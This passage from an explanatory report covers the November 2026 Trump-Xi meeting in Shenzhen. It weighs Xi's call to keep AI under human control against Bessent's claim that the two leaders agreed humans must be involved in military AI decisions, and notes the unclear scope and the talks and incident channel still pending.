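Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) listed Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi on the Chinese side. Wang and Cai had both been at Filoli. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sat with Trump.

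Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the Chinese readout did not mention the chip restrictions. Xi's complaint about export controls had been one of the clearest passages in the Chinese text from Woodside. He may have preferred to deal with the chips privately, and the omission does not show that he had accepted the restrictions.

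The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less well documented. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks, and Xi's published remark about human control does not mention the military. Bessent is a better source than the anonymous ones who predicted a ban on autonomous weapons before Woodside, because he attended the meeting and spoke under his own name, but he was also presenting the trip as a success.

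His wording leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, but he later said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, a rule that armed forces already follow in practice. Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

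Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Lima statement doesn't set those limits either.

The officials' talks were due to resume on 27 November. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were meeting online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. The report appeared before that date, and whether the officials met that day remains unconfirmed. The incident channel was also unfinished. The White House had announced in September that the two countries had agreed to establish it, but by the Shenzhen summit The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to "explore" such a mechanism.

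Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January 2027, and the officials responsible for extending it now also ran the AI dialogue.
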